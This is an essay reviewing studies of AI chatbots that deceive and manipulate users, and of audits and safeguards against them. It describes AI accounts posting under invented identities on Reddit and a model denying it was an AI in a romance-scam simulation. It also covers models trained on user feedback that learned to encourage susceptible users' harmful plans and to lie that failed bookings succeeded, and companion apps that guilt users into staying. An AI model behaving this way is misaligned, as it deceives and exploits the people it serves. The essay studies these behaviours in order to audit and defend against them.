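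Ho (2025) reports that the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. The moderators then informed the members, who had not been asked for consent. Many members objected to being experimented on in secret. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* adds that the university's ethics board had originally approved arguments based on values, and that the study went beyond what the board had approved.

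Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and considered legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university defended its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that by late May 2025, the researchers had apologised and said they would not publish the results.

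The researchers, the moderators and Reddit all agree that the accounts claimed false identities and posted for months. Even without publication, this is enough to show that AI accounts with invented lives can take part in a large, closely moderated forum without its moderators stopping the experiment.

The persuasion results justify little more than further research. Without a full paper and data, others cannot check how the researchers chose the posts, which human comments they used for comparison or how they handled comments that moderators removed. Even a reliable count of deltas would not show how much the false identities contributed. Measuring that would require showing similar people the same argument with and without the false identity. A published paper could answer the question only if the study included such a comparison.

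The statement that nobody raised concerns about AI is also weaker evidence than a measurement of detection, because some users may have suspected a bot and moved on without replying. There is no false-alarm rate either, so d′ cannot be calculated.

### A week with an attentive stranger

Romance scammers rely on a longer relationship to build trust before they ask for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage without the romance or the theft. Each participant texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The researchers said the study was about how people form relationships online. They did not reveal that one partner was a language model, and the model denied being an AI if asked.

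Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They then rated each partner on three established questionnaires. The first measures emotional trust and whether the partner seems reliable, the second measures trust in people met online, and the third measures how connected someone feels during a conversation. The researchers averaged the scores into an overall measure of trust.

Participants trusted the AI partner significantly more overall (p = 0.007). The difference was significant for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020), but not for reliability (p = 0.076) or online trust (p = 0.085). The AI's advantage was therefore mainly emotional. One participant called the AI "a very good listener".

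On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human 18%, or about ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant. Because the same 22 people answered both requests, its significance depends on how many agreed to both. In an exact test for paired answers, the difference is significant only if everyone who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's (p = 0.03). If even one of them refused the AI, p rises to 0.07. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may have had more use for one of them.

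The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who messaged participants as part of their regular work. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. The AI may have earned their trust largely because it could be available and show interest for longer than an employee could, rather than because it handled emotions more skilfully. Scam targets would still be at risk, because a real operation could offer the same constant attention.

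Several participants briefly suspected their AI partner, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all decided it was human. One asked the partner whether he was using AI to write his replies, and believed his explanation that he was typing between work projects.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, with participants reinterpreting oddities they had earlier explained away. The task had also become easier, because participants now knew an AI was present and only had to decide which of two familiar partners it was.

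A score of 20 out of 22 gives a d′ of about 1.9 under the formula for choosing between two partners, which is far above the scores in the Turing tests. Jones and Bergen's judges knew that one partner was a machine but had only minutes to compare the two, while Gressel and colleagues' participants could think back over a week of messages. A warning may therefore help more when people have a long history with the partner, though 22 people and one older system are not enough to establish this.

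The experiment probably understates some risks, because most participants came from a university community and may be more familiar with technology than the typical scam target. It probably overstates others, because the researchers required participants to keep talking every day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Installing a harmless app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

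### Believing the wrong biography

The human partners in that experiment also worked from profiles written for the study. A participant who trusted one of them was right to think that a person was typing, but could still be wrong about who that person was. An AI detector would not have detected this mistake. The researchers did not measure how much of either profile people believed, but one participant became sure that the AI was a software developer who worked from home and missed his parents, and wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

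Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested a narrower kind of false identity, in which someone poses as a particular person. In each of ten groups of three people who knew each other, one player chatted by text with the other two. One of those two wrote as themselves, and the other imitated that person. The players discussed a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a roof, and could not ask questions that only the real person could answer.

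The questioners picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing. Those who chose wrongly were still 72% confident on average. No AI took part in these rounds, so the result shows that people can mistake who is writing even among humans they know well.

Wellyanto and colleagues built an AI imitation of a member of their team from ten years of his messages. His friends and colleagues picked the AI as the real person over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked him over the AI in 13 of 20. Both results could be due to chance, so the study does not show that the AI imitates him better than his friends do, or that people can reliably tell the two apart.

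The ban on personal questions makes the game harder than many real encounters. Someone who receives an odd message from a friend can call them or ask about something only the two of them know. The readers of the debt forum can't do this, because they have never met the single mother and the bot can invent an answer to any question about her life. Telling them that the author is an AI would reveal that she is fictional, but if a human employee had made her up, they could find out only by learning who was behind the account.

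## Auditing chatbots for emotional pressure fitted to the user

A user sees only the replies that a chatbot writes to her. If she tries to cancel and it appeals to her sense of duty because she has mentioned that her brothers rely on her, she cannot tell whether it would have let a more self-assured customer cancel without argument. An auditor can find out by posing as both customers and comparing the replies.

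### Changing only the user

The auditor sends a chatbot the same request from people who seem to differ in one respect, then compares the replies. A basic audit has six steps:

1. Write a request on which the company and the user may want different things, such as "I'm thinking of cancelling. Should I?"
2. Write short self-descriptions that suggest different identities, in many wordings each, and keep one version of the request without any.
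3. Send every combination many times, each time from a new account, so that the chatbot cannot draw on earlier conversations.
4. Have coders who cannot see the self-descriptions score each reply for its emotional content and for the direction of its advice.
5. Repeat the test with users who have just renewed, from whom the company has nothing to lose.
6. Show the replies to volunteers and measure what they decide.

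Auditors must choose the self-descriptions carefully, because some facts about a user should change the advice. A chatbot should answer someone in debt differently from someone with money to spare. But "I hate letting people down" is no reason to keep a subscription, so if the advice changes after that sentence, the auditor needs to find out why.

For emotional content, coders can start from the list of 17 tactics in the warning interface that Smith and colleagues tested. The list groups tactics such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority into emotional, cognitive and social pressure.

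The following example uses invented numbers. Two chatbots each send 200 replies to each kind of user.

| User's self-description | Chatbot A: emotional appeals | Chatbot A: advises staying | Chatbot B: emotional appeals | Chatbot B: advises staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| "I usually make up my own mind" | 10% | 23% | 10% | 24% |
| "I hate letting people down" | 34% | 52% | 34% | 26% |

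Both chatbots use more emotional appeals with the dutiful user. Chatbot B's appeals may just be meant to comfort her, since its advice hardly changes. Chatbot A also tells her to stay more than twice as often as it tells the independent user, which is in the company's interest. The gap in emotional appeals between these two users is 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 32 if the replies are independent. Replies to the same wording tend to be alike, so a realistic interval would be wider.

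The test with renewed users helps to separate sympathy from salesmanship. Suppose chatbot A makes emotional appeals to 14% of dutiful users who have just renewed, and to 10% of independent ones. Then

$$(34-10)-(14-10)=20$$

so 20 of the 24 points appear only when the company could lose a subscriber.

A reply can look manipulative and still have no effect, so the audit also needs to test replies on people. Suppose 900 volunteers who hate letting people down decide whether to spend part of their study fee on a subscription. One group of 300 reads the replies that chatbot A wrote for dutiful users, and 40% subscribe. A second group reads its replies to users who gave no self-description, and 30% subscribe. The third reads its replies to independent users, and 29% subscribe. Fitting the reply to the user adds about 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18.

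The audit includes a group that receives replies fitted to the wrong kind of user because a mismatch can itself do harm. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals personalised for the wrong kind of recipient consistently did worse than generic ones. An auditor who compared only matched and mismatched replies would therefore overstate the benefit of tailoring.

Volunteers should make a decision as well as give ratings. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment, described below, in which a chatbot's style changed people's confidence without detectably changing their choices. Volunteers can also rate themselves on the EPA scales before and after reading, which would show whether the reply changed their view of their own role. They should know they are in a study, unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment.

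### How a chatbot learns whom to press

Training can produce targeted pressure that a company never asked for. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to get a thumbs-up from users. Of every 100 users, 98 approve only of sound advice and two approve only when the chatbot encourages a harmful plan. The chatbot gets 98 thumbs-up if it gives everyone sound advice and two if it encourages everyone. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can get all 100, so training favours using whatever clues distinguish them.

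In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained for safety. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies, and further training made the approved replies more likely. Some users told the model, acting as a therapy chatbot, about a temptation such as taking drugs, and approved if it encouraged them to give in. When all users behaved this way, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

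The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible, by giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users while giving the others appropriate advice. It could do so even when the background did not explicitly call them gullible. To show the difference, the researchers gave the trained model two users who differed only in their character traits, which is the comparison an audit needs.

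Standard safety tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored about the same on these tests as it had before training. An average can miss targeting, as the invented chatbot A illustrates. If 2% of its users are dutiful and the rest are independent, it makes emotional appeals in 10.5% of replies overall, compared with 10% if it treated everyone as independent.

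Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data, although it improved the model's test scores. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In one of these, a travel assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It stopped lying once the filter was in place, but began to talk users out of the trip.

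This early result came from small models and simulated users, whose feedback the researchers had designed to reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users giving such feedback would be enough to produce the same result. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Later work supports parts of this account. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Cheng and colleagues, which found that several language models flatter people seeking personal advice more than human advisers do. In follow-up experiments, this flattering advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. These findings concern users in general rather than only those who are especially susceptible.

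Akbulut and colleagues also found unplanned emotional pressure in their own work. During a pilot for a study of relationship advice, their chatbot sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions to stop this. They don't say whether training on user feedback caused the behavior.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

When a user says goodbye to a chatbot, the company may want them to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and coded them for emotional manipulation.

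An audit of six companion apps found emotional pressure in 37.4% of the 1,000 replies that five of them gave to users' goodbyes. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none. A companion app can therefore let users leave without pressuring them, although one app is too few to show that its focus on wellbeing made the difference.

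The rates apply only to conversations that end with a goodbye. People said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of real chats, and more often in longer ones.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, choose a goodbye message and read one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. Another 1,137 people read the same kinds of reply from a fictional app and said how likely they would be to stop using it. The last column of the table is an interpretation that does not come from the paper.

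| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) | Role offered to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints at something more to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | None in particular |
| Grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | Captive |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | Someone who owes a reply |
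| Complains that it is too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | New friend leaving early |
| Says that it needs the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | Sole support of a dependant |
| Says a neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | None |

Another 3.2% ignored the goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies evidently used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral goodbye. The paper's abstract reports increases of up to 14 times, but its table shows that the most effective reply produced nearly 16 times as many messages and only about six times as much extra time, with people staying an average of 98 seconds. The hint worked by making people curious, and other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed.

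This audit compared apps but did not test whether each app treats different users differently. GPT-4o followed the same general instructions throughout, and the pressure appeared after only a few messages, so the figures measure how the apps treat users by default. To find out whether Talkie, for example, puts more pressure on lonely users, an auditor would have to repeat the test with users who differ in how lonely they seem.

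### Which replies are altercasting

A manipulative reply is altercasting if it gives the user a role whose duties include staying. The clearest case in the experiment is "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" This is tact altercasting, because the companion gives the user a role without explicitly stating it. By playing a dependant, it makes her responsible for its feelings, and someone in that role should not walk away.

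Complaining that the user is leaving too soon is a milder case of altercasting, because it presents her as a friend with some obligation to stay. Demanding an answer relies more on ordinary manners than on any particular relationship. The companion that grabs the user's arm casts her as a captive, but it controls her by pretended force, since a captive has no duty to stay. The hint relies only on the user's curiosity. If we count only the needy replies as altercasting, it made up about 8% of all replies from the five apps, or roughly one in five of the manipulative ones.

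In the experiment, the needy reply kept people for the shortest time of the five, and guilt did not explain any of its effect. It also made people much more likely to say they would quit the app. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to matter little in a brief chat, because people feel it mainly towards those they are close to. They compared 5-minute and 15-minute conversations only for the hint, and found no difference. The woman who has confided in her chatbot for months may feel much more responsible for it than people felt for Jessie.

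Some people seemed to accept the role. After repeated pleas, one participant assured the companion that it had been "more than enough". Another wrote that they were leaving and that the companion would now stop existing, then added "lol". Of the people who replied to the needy message, 54% were polite, but politeness is weak evidence that they felt responsible for the companion. The researchers did not measure whether people saw themselves differently afterwards.

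### When the chatbot has a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied decisions more serious than when to close an app, though only hypothetical ones. The 233 participants considered either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

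The neutral agent was told to help the user. The manipulative agent earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. A third agent had the same aim and a list of manipulative tactics from psychology.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
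| Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the agent helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the agent helpful, emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one, but the gap between the agents is still large. The list of tactics did not lead more people to harmful options. An agent with a harmful aim could evidently pursue it without the list.

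Most people still found the manipulative agents helpful, so auditors would not have caught them from satisfaction ratings. An auditor who looked only for guilt would have missed most of the pressure. When discussing emotional problems, the agent with the list used guilt in 5.1% of its replies and pleasant feelings in 45.8%.

All three agents, including the neutral one, received each participant's personality traits, so the experiment does not show how much this information helped them. Measuring the effect of tailoring would require a manipulative agent that did not receive these traits.

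### A chatbot that resembles its user

An agent that knows someone's personality can also imitate it. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, tested whether this makes people feel closer to a chatbot they know to be artificial. In the first of three experiments, 89 people chatted with an anxious version of GPT-4 and a calm one. They then rated how similar they felt to each one, how well it had understood them and whether they would chat with it again.

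People generally felt closer to the calm chatbot, but the more anxious they were themselves, the closer they felt to the anxious one (a correlation of 0.30). In a second experiment with 97 people, more extroverted participants felt closer to an extroverted chatbot (a correlation of 0.28). These correlations are modest, but everyone in each experiment met the same two characters, so the differences in how close people felt depended on the match between person and chatbot and not just on one character being more pleasant.

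In the third experiment, 100 people completed a personality questionnaire. Each then chatted with two versions of GPT-4.1, one that matched their personality and one that had the opposite personality. The matching version felt closer to 64% of them, and the average difference in closeness was just over half a standard deviation.

Participants may have preferred chatbots with personalities like their own partly because those chatbots were more pleasant. For an agreeable participant, the opposite chatbot was disagreeable, and the opposite chatbots wrote fewer positive messages and more negative ones. The preference was also stronger among more agreeable participants. A better comparison would be a chatbot with another participant's personality, which would differ from the user's without being its opposite.

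A chatbot that displays anxiety because its user is anxious is faking an identity chosen for that user. People still bonded with the chatbot when they knew it was artificial, so an AI label would give limited protection. The experiments measured how close people felt, and the chatbots asked nothing of them, so it remains unknown whether people would also do more for a chatbot like themselves. OneReach.ai, a company that sells conversational software, partly funded the research, and one of the researchers advises the company.

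### The dispute over tailored persuasion

Research on persuasion comes closer to measuring how tailoring affects people's beliefs, if not their actions, though its results seem to conflict. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic personal information about the other, such as demographic details. When GPT-4 had this information, its opponents had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards its position than people who debated a human. Without it, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant.

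The version published in 2025 had 900 participants. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports its main results as an 81.2% increase in odds and a 64.4% success rate for GPT-4. These appear to be the same result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%. The 64.4% is therefore how often GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human, not the share of opponents it persuaded.

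Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gain from personalisation in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Giving the model personal information moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of a basic instruction to be persuasive. Training open models to choose more persuasive replies added 2.32 points.

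The 81% figure compares GPT-4 that had personal information with humans who didn't, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had without that information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that had the information with models that didn't, which is the right comparison for an auditor who wants to isolate the effect of tailoring.

The measures also differ, and a large increase in odds can describe the same outcome as a small average shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35% of people move towards a human opponent's position. Raising the odds by 81.7% increases that share to about 49%. If each of the additional people moves by three points on a scale of 0 to 100, the average opinion shifts by only 0.43 points.

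The task may matter too. In a free conversation, people reveal their concerns as they talk, so a model can adapt its arguments without a profile. A more rigid debate gives it less opportunity to adapt. Yazan and colleagues note that Salvi and colleagues found personalisation persuasive only when people's opinions were weak or moderate.

Evidence from 2026 gives little support to the idea that personal details make a chatbot more persuasive in general. Yazan and colleagues told 407 people about a fictional flood barrier and the budget experts recommended for its risks. A chatbot then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. In one version, it explained the arguments with examples from the person's job, studies or hobbies. In another, it added praise and emojis. A third version did both, and a plain version did neither. The plain version was the most persuasive. Adding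 only personal examples or only praise and emojis made the chatbot less persuasive, while adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version.

That chatbot said it was basing its explanation on the person's background, which may have felt like a sales technique. Even the plain version led most people who had approved the experts' budget to reject it. Without that version as a control, researchers could easily have attributed the chatbot's influence to personalisation. Yazan and colleagues describe a similar case in research by Lin and colleagues, where personalisation looked like the best strategy in three experiments, but a fourth with an untailored control found no significant difference.

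In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for five days. Their sense of closeness to it changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it remembered them or had a profile of them. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. These chatbots were instructed not to heighten emotion, so the results may not apply to chatbots that do.

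A small experiment found a larger effect when a chatbot adapted to the user's state during a conversation. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received these measurements. Across all conversations, including later ones in which people knew about the sensing, participants moved towards the chatbot's view 53% of the time when it had the data and 26% when it did not.

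However, when the chatbot had the data, it was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It did not get these instructions without the data, so they may have helped even if the measurements revealed little about how anyone felt. The experiment still identifies a problem for auditors, because a chatbot could respond to signals that never appear in a transcript, and written self-descriptions would not reveal this.

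*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that whether personalisation works matters less than which kind works best. That seems right for emotional pressure. Adapting an argument to someone's age or profession is very different from choosing a plea because they hate letting people down, so evidence that the first has little effect does not rule out an effect from the second.

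A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. If tailoring moved 2% of people by 20 points and nobody else, the average shift would be 0.4 points, almost the same as the figure from Hackenburg and colleagues. They don't report such a pattern, but an audit should check for it by analysing the most susceptible users separately.

### When the model gets the role

Roles can also influence the chatbot. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave pairs of language models unequal jobs, such as school principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and most of the models changed how they spoke. GPT-4.1 used "I" and similar words less often as the senior partner than as the junior (1.7% of its words versus 2.3%), and "we" and similar words more often (3.7% versus 2.9%). Human leaders show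 the same pattern.

The roles also affected what the models agreed to. In one test, a model tried to change its partner's mind, and in another, it made a request the partner should refuse.

| Model | Persuaded by a junior | Persuaded by a senior | Obeyed a junior's unsafe request | Obeyed a senior's unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
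| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

All six models yielded more often to a senior partner than to a junior one, though the differences were only two to six percentage points. GPT-5 judged the outcomes and agreed with human judges about four times in five, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But errors in judging would have to depend on the partner's rank to produce the consistent difference.

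The researchers also described the effect to the models and told them not to show it. GPT-5 then gave in to fewer than 2% of persuasion attempts and 0.3% of unsafe requests, whatever its partner's rank. This removed nearly all the bias but also made GPT-5 almost impossible to persuade, which would be a drawback when its partner was right. Llama 3.1 8B still gave in to seniors more often than to juniors, by 4.9 points, down from 6.1.

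*Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the research, raises the possibility that a user could weaken a chatbot's safeguards by claiming to be a judge or a doctor. This would be altercasting aimed at the chatbot. The experiment did not test it directly, because the researchers assigned both roles and neither model had reason to doubt the other's role.

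The role a company gives its chatbot could also affect how the chatbot treats users. A model playing a devoted partner might plead with a departing user more than the same model playing an assistant. An auditor should therefore keep the role the same while varying the user, then repeat the test with a different role.

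## Choosing safeguards

An audit can show that a chatbot puts more pressure on dutiful users, but the company or a regulator still has to decide what to change. The chatbot influenced the sleepless woman in four steps: it claimed to be a fellow sufferer, inferred from her messages that she feels responsible for others, pleaded with her, and led her to accept the role of the strong one. A safeguard that stops the false claim may not stop the chatbot from leading her into that role.

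### The false claim of identity

The simplest safeguard is a notice that the user is dealing with an AI. It takes almost no effort to display and corrects one false belief, that a person is typing. In the label experiments, it also made kind messages somewhat less moving, so it has a drawback for honest services too.

The notice would have done little for the woman because she already knew she was talking to a chatbot. People have bonded with chatbots that shared their personality, even when they knew the chatbots were artificial. In the friend and scrooge game, a target that saw itself as a friend usually cooperated even with a known scrooge. People are probably less forgiving, but the model shows why a notice about the sender can fail to change how users see their own role.

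A fuller notice could add that the character's life is invented and that the company earns money if the user stays. Unlike the word "AI" alone, this would correct the story about the sick father and reveal the commercial aim.

The timing of reminders that a chatbot is an AI also matters. In *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026) discuss a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide shortly after a Character.ai companion, playing his girlfriend, asked him to "come home" to it. They infer that he already knew it was an AI. They also argue that a sudden reminder during a romantic exchange could distress a user, because "girlfriend" and "AI" fit together badly, which produces high deflection. They suggest studying a gradual change in the chatbot's manner, from girlfriend to friend to personal assistant to AI.

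A gradual change would spare the user a shock but leave the false impression in place longer. Showing the notice before any intimacy develops, and outside the character's messages, would avoid much of the problem.

Readers of the debt forum need a safeguard other than labeling, because the bot's owner doesn't want to label it. The forum could require proof of identity, but it would have to decide what members should prove. Checking that each account belongs to a real person would stop a simple bot, but not an employee of the lender who poses as the same single mother. Checking loan records would test the claim that readers rely on, but people in debt often post because nobody knows who they are. A verified member can also sell the account or paste in a chatbot's text. None of the detection experiments described earlier tested such checks, so the argument for them is based only on reasoning.

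### What the chatbot infers about the user

A chatbot has to detect a user's sense of duty before it can exploit it. A company can make this harder by not storing personal traits between conversations, or by keeping them away from any system that sells or renews subscriptions. It can also let users see and delete what it has stored.

The evidence that this would reduce manipulation is indirect. Personal details added little to political persuasion on average, but the models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained learned to single out the few users who would reward harmful advice. Deleting stored profiles also wouldn't remove information from the current conversation, in which the woman may mention her brothers again. And it would burden her, because she would have to explain her father's stroke every night.

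China's rules for companion services, which took effect in July 2026, show how hard it is to limit inference itself. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, providers may not pass users' conversations to third parties without clear consent, unless another law allows it. They need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information, and they must let users copy and delete their chat histories. Yet the same rules require providers to collect users' ages and emergency contacts and to recognise minors, extreme distress and signs of dependence, which they can't do without inferring a good deal about each user.

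Limiting what a system may use an inferred trait for therefore makes more sense than banning the inference. A chatbot could use signs of exhaustion to suggest rest or offer help, but not to choose a sales message. Outsiders cannot see how a system uses a trait internally, but they can run the paired-user audit to check whether its advice changes when only the user's temperament differs.

European law covers part of this step. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. The Act defines these as systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. That definition would cover a chatbot that secretly read heart rate and pupil size, like the one in *Sensed but Not Told*, but not one that inferred loneliness from a user's typed words. EU data protection law applies to both and lets people object to profiling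 for direct marketing. The EU was still negotiating proposed changes to that law when its amendments to the AI Act entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Emotional pressure during the conversation

A warning can appear while a chatbot is pressuring the user. The best evidence for this approach comes from DISARM, an interface that Smith and colleagues built. Their 488 American participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were. Each then picked a topic on which they had expressed little belief or confidence, and exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot that secretly steered them towards a harmful view. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

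After the third reply, 238 participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and what hidden incentive it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without warnings.

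On a scale of 0 to 100, people without the interface moved 15.3 points on average towards the chatbot's view, and people with it moved 3.3. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 16.3. The 78% reduction mentioned earlier compares these averages, but individuals varied widely. If the shifts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person without the interface would move further towards the chatbot's view than a randomly chosen person with it about 64% of the time.

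The interface changed people's trust in the chatbot more than their plans to act on its advice. Trust in the chatbot's good intentions averaged 3.5 out of 7 with the interface and 5.0 without it, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. The difference in intention to act on its advice was 0.52 standard deviations. People rarely used the warnings to confront the chatbot. They carried on with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and questioned its motives in fewer than 5%.

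DISARM would be hard to use outside a laboratory because it took the tactics from the chatbot's own plan, which a company that manipulates its users is unlikely to share. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately, with kappa scores of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with the researchers was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. An interface that relied on such a model would miss real pressure and flag ordinary kindness, and the experiment could not show what harm such false alarms would do.

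The experiment also tested all the features together, so the opening notice alone may account for much of the effect. It measured beliefs in only a single half-hour session, and people who see warnings every day may stop reading them. Smith and colleagues cite older research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias felt more pressure to follow the advice, even though they distrusted it. A user who fears hurting a companion's feelings might react the same way.

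Warnings also leave users to defend themselves repeatedly against the same chatbot. Smith and colleagues argue that when a user objects, the system should drop its hidden aim, present other views or hand the conversation to an agent without the same incentive. A company can test for this before release by having a simulated user write "please stop trying to talk me round", then checking whether the next ten replies contain less pressure or just a different kind.

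Training models not to pressure users has had mixed results. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, neither safety examples nor a filter reliably prevented manipulation. Removing the reward for manipulation may work better than penalising each tactic. A company could stop training on signals such as time spent in the app or subscription renewals, although it would lose some information about what users like.

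A simpler safeguard for subscriptions is to show a plain cancellation page, with no involvement from the chatbot, when a user writes that she wants to cancel. The company loses its most persuasive means of keeping her as a customer, and an inspector can check the page in a minute. The page would not help if the chatbot had spent the previous month telling her that it could not cope without her.

### The role the user accepts

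The woman may still think of herself as the strong one after she learns why the chatbot called her that. DISARM's list of tactics includes flattery, but she would not learn from a "flattery" label that she had taken on a duty. A more useful label might read "This reply makes you responsible for the chatbot's feelings." Researchers could test such a label by asking people how they see themselves in the conversation before and after they read it.

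Campos-Castillo and colleagues offer a longer-term remedy based on power-dependence theory, in which a person depends more on someone when she has fewer other sources of what they provide. In research that Campos-Castillo and colleagues cite, users of the companion app Replika valued its support more when they had nobody else, and some believed it had needs they could meet. People with less power in a relationship also tend to take the other side's perspective more readily. An isolated user may therefore be unusually easy to put in the role of caretaker.

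Their remedy is a chatbot that helps people find other company, for instance by teaching social skills or suggesting local groups. If their account is right, this would weaken the role by giving the user other people to rely on. But it works slowly, and a company that depends on subscription income has little reason to do it well. An auditor could check how often the chatbot refers lonely test users to other people, and whether it still does so just before their subscriptions are due for renewal.

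### Emotional norms for chatbots

Campos-Castillo and colleagues also propose using affect control theory to decide which replies a chatbot may send. The system would generate several candidate replies, calculate the deflection of each from the identities of the chatbot and the user, and avoid any reply whose deflection was above a set limit. In their example, romantic behaviour between "girlfriend" and "boyfriend" has low deflection, but the same behaviour towards a child has high deflection, so the system could block romantic replies as soon as the user mentioned being 14.

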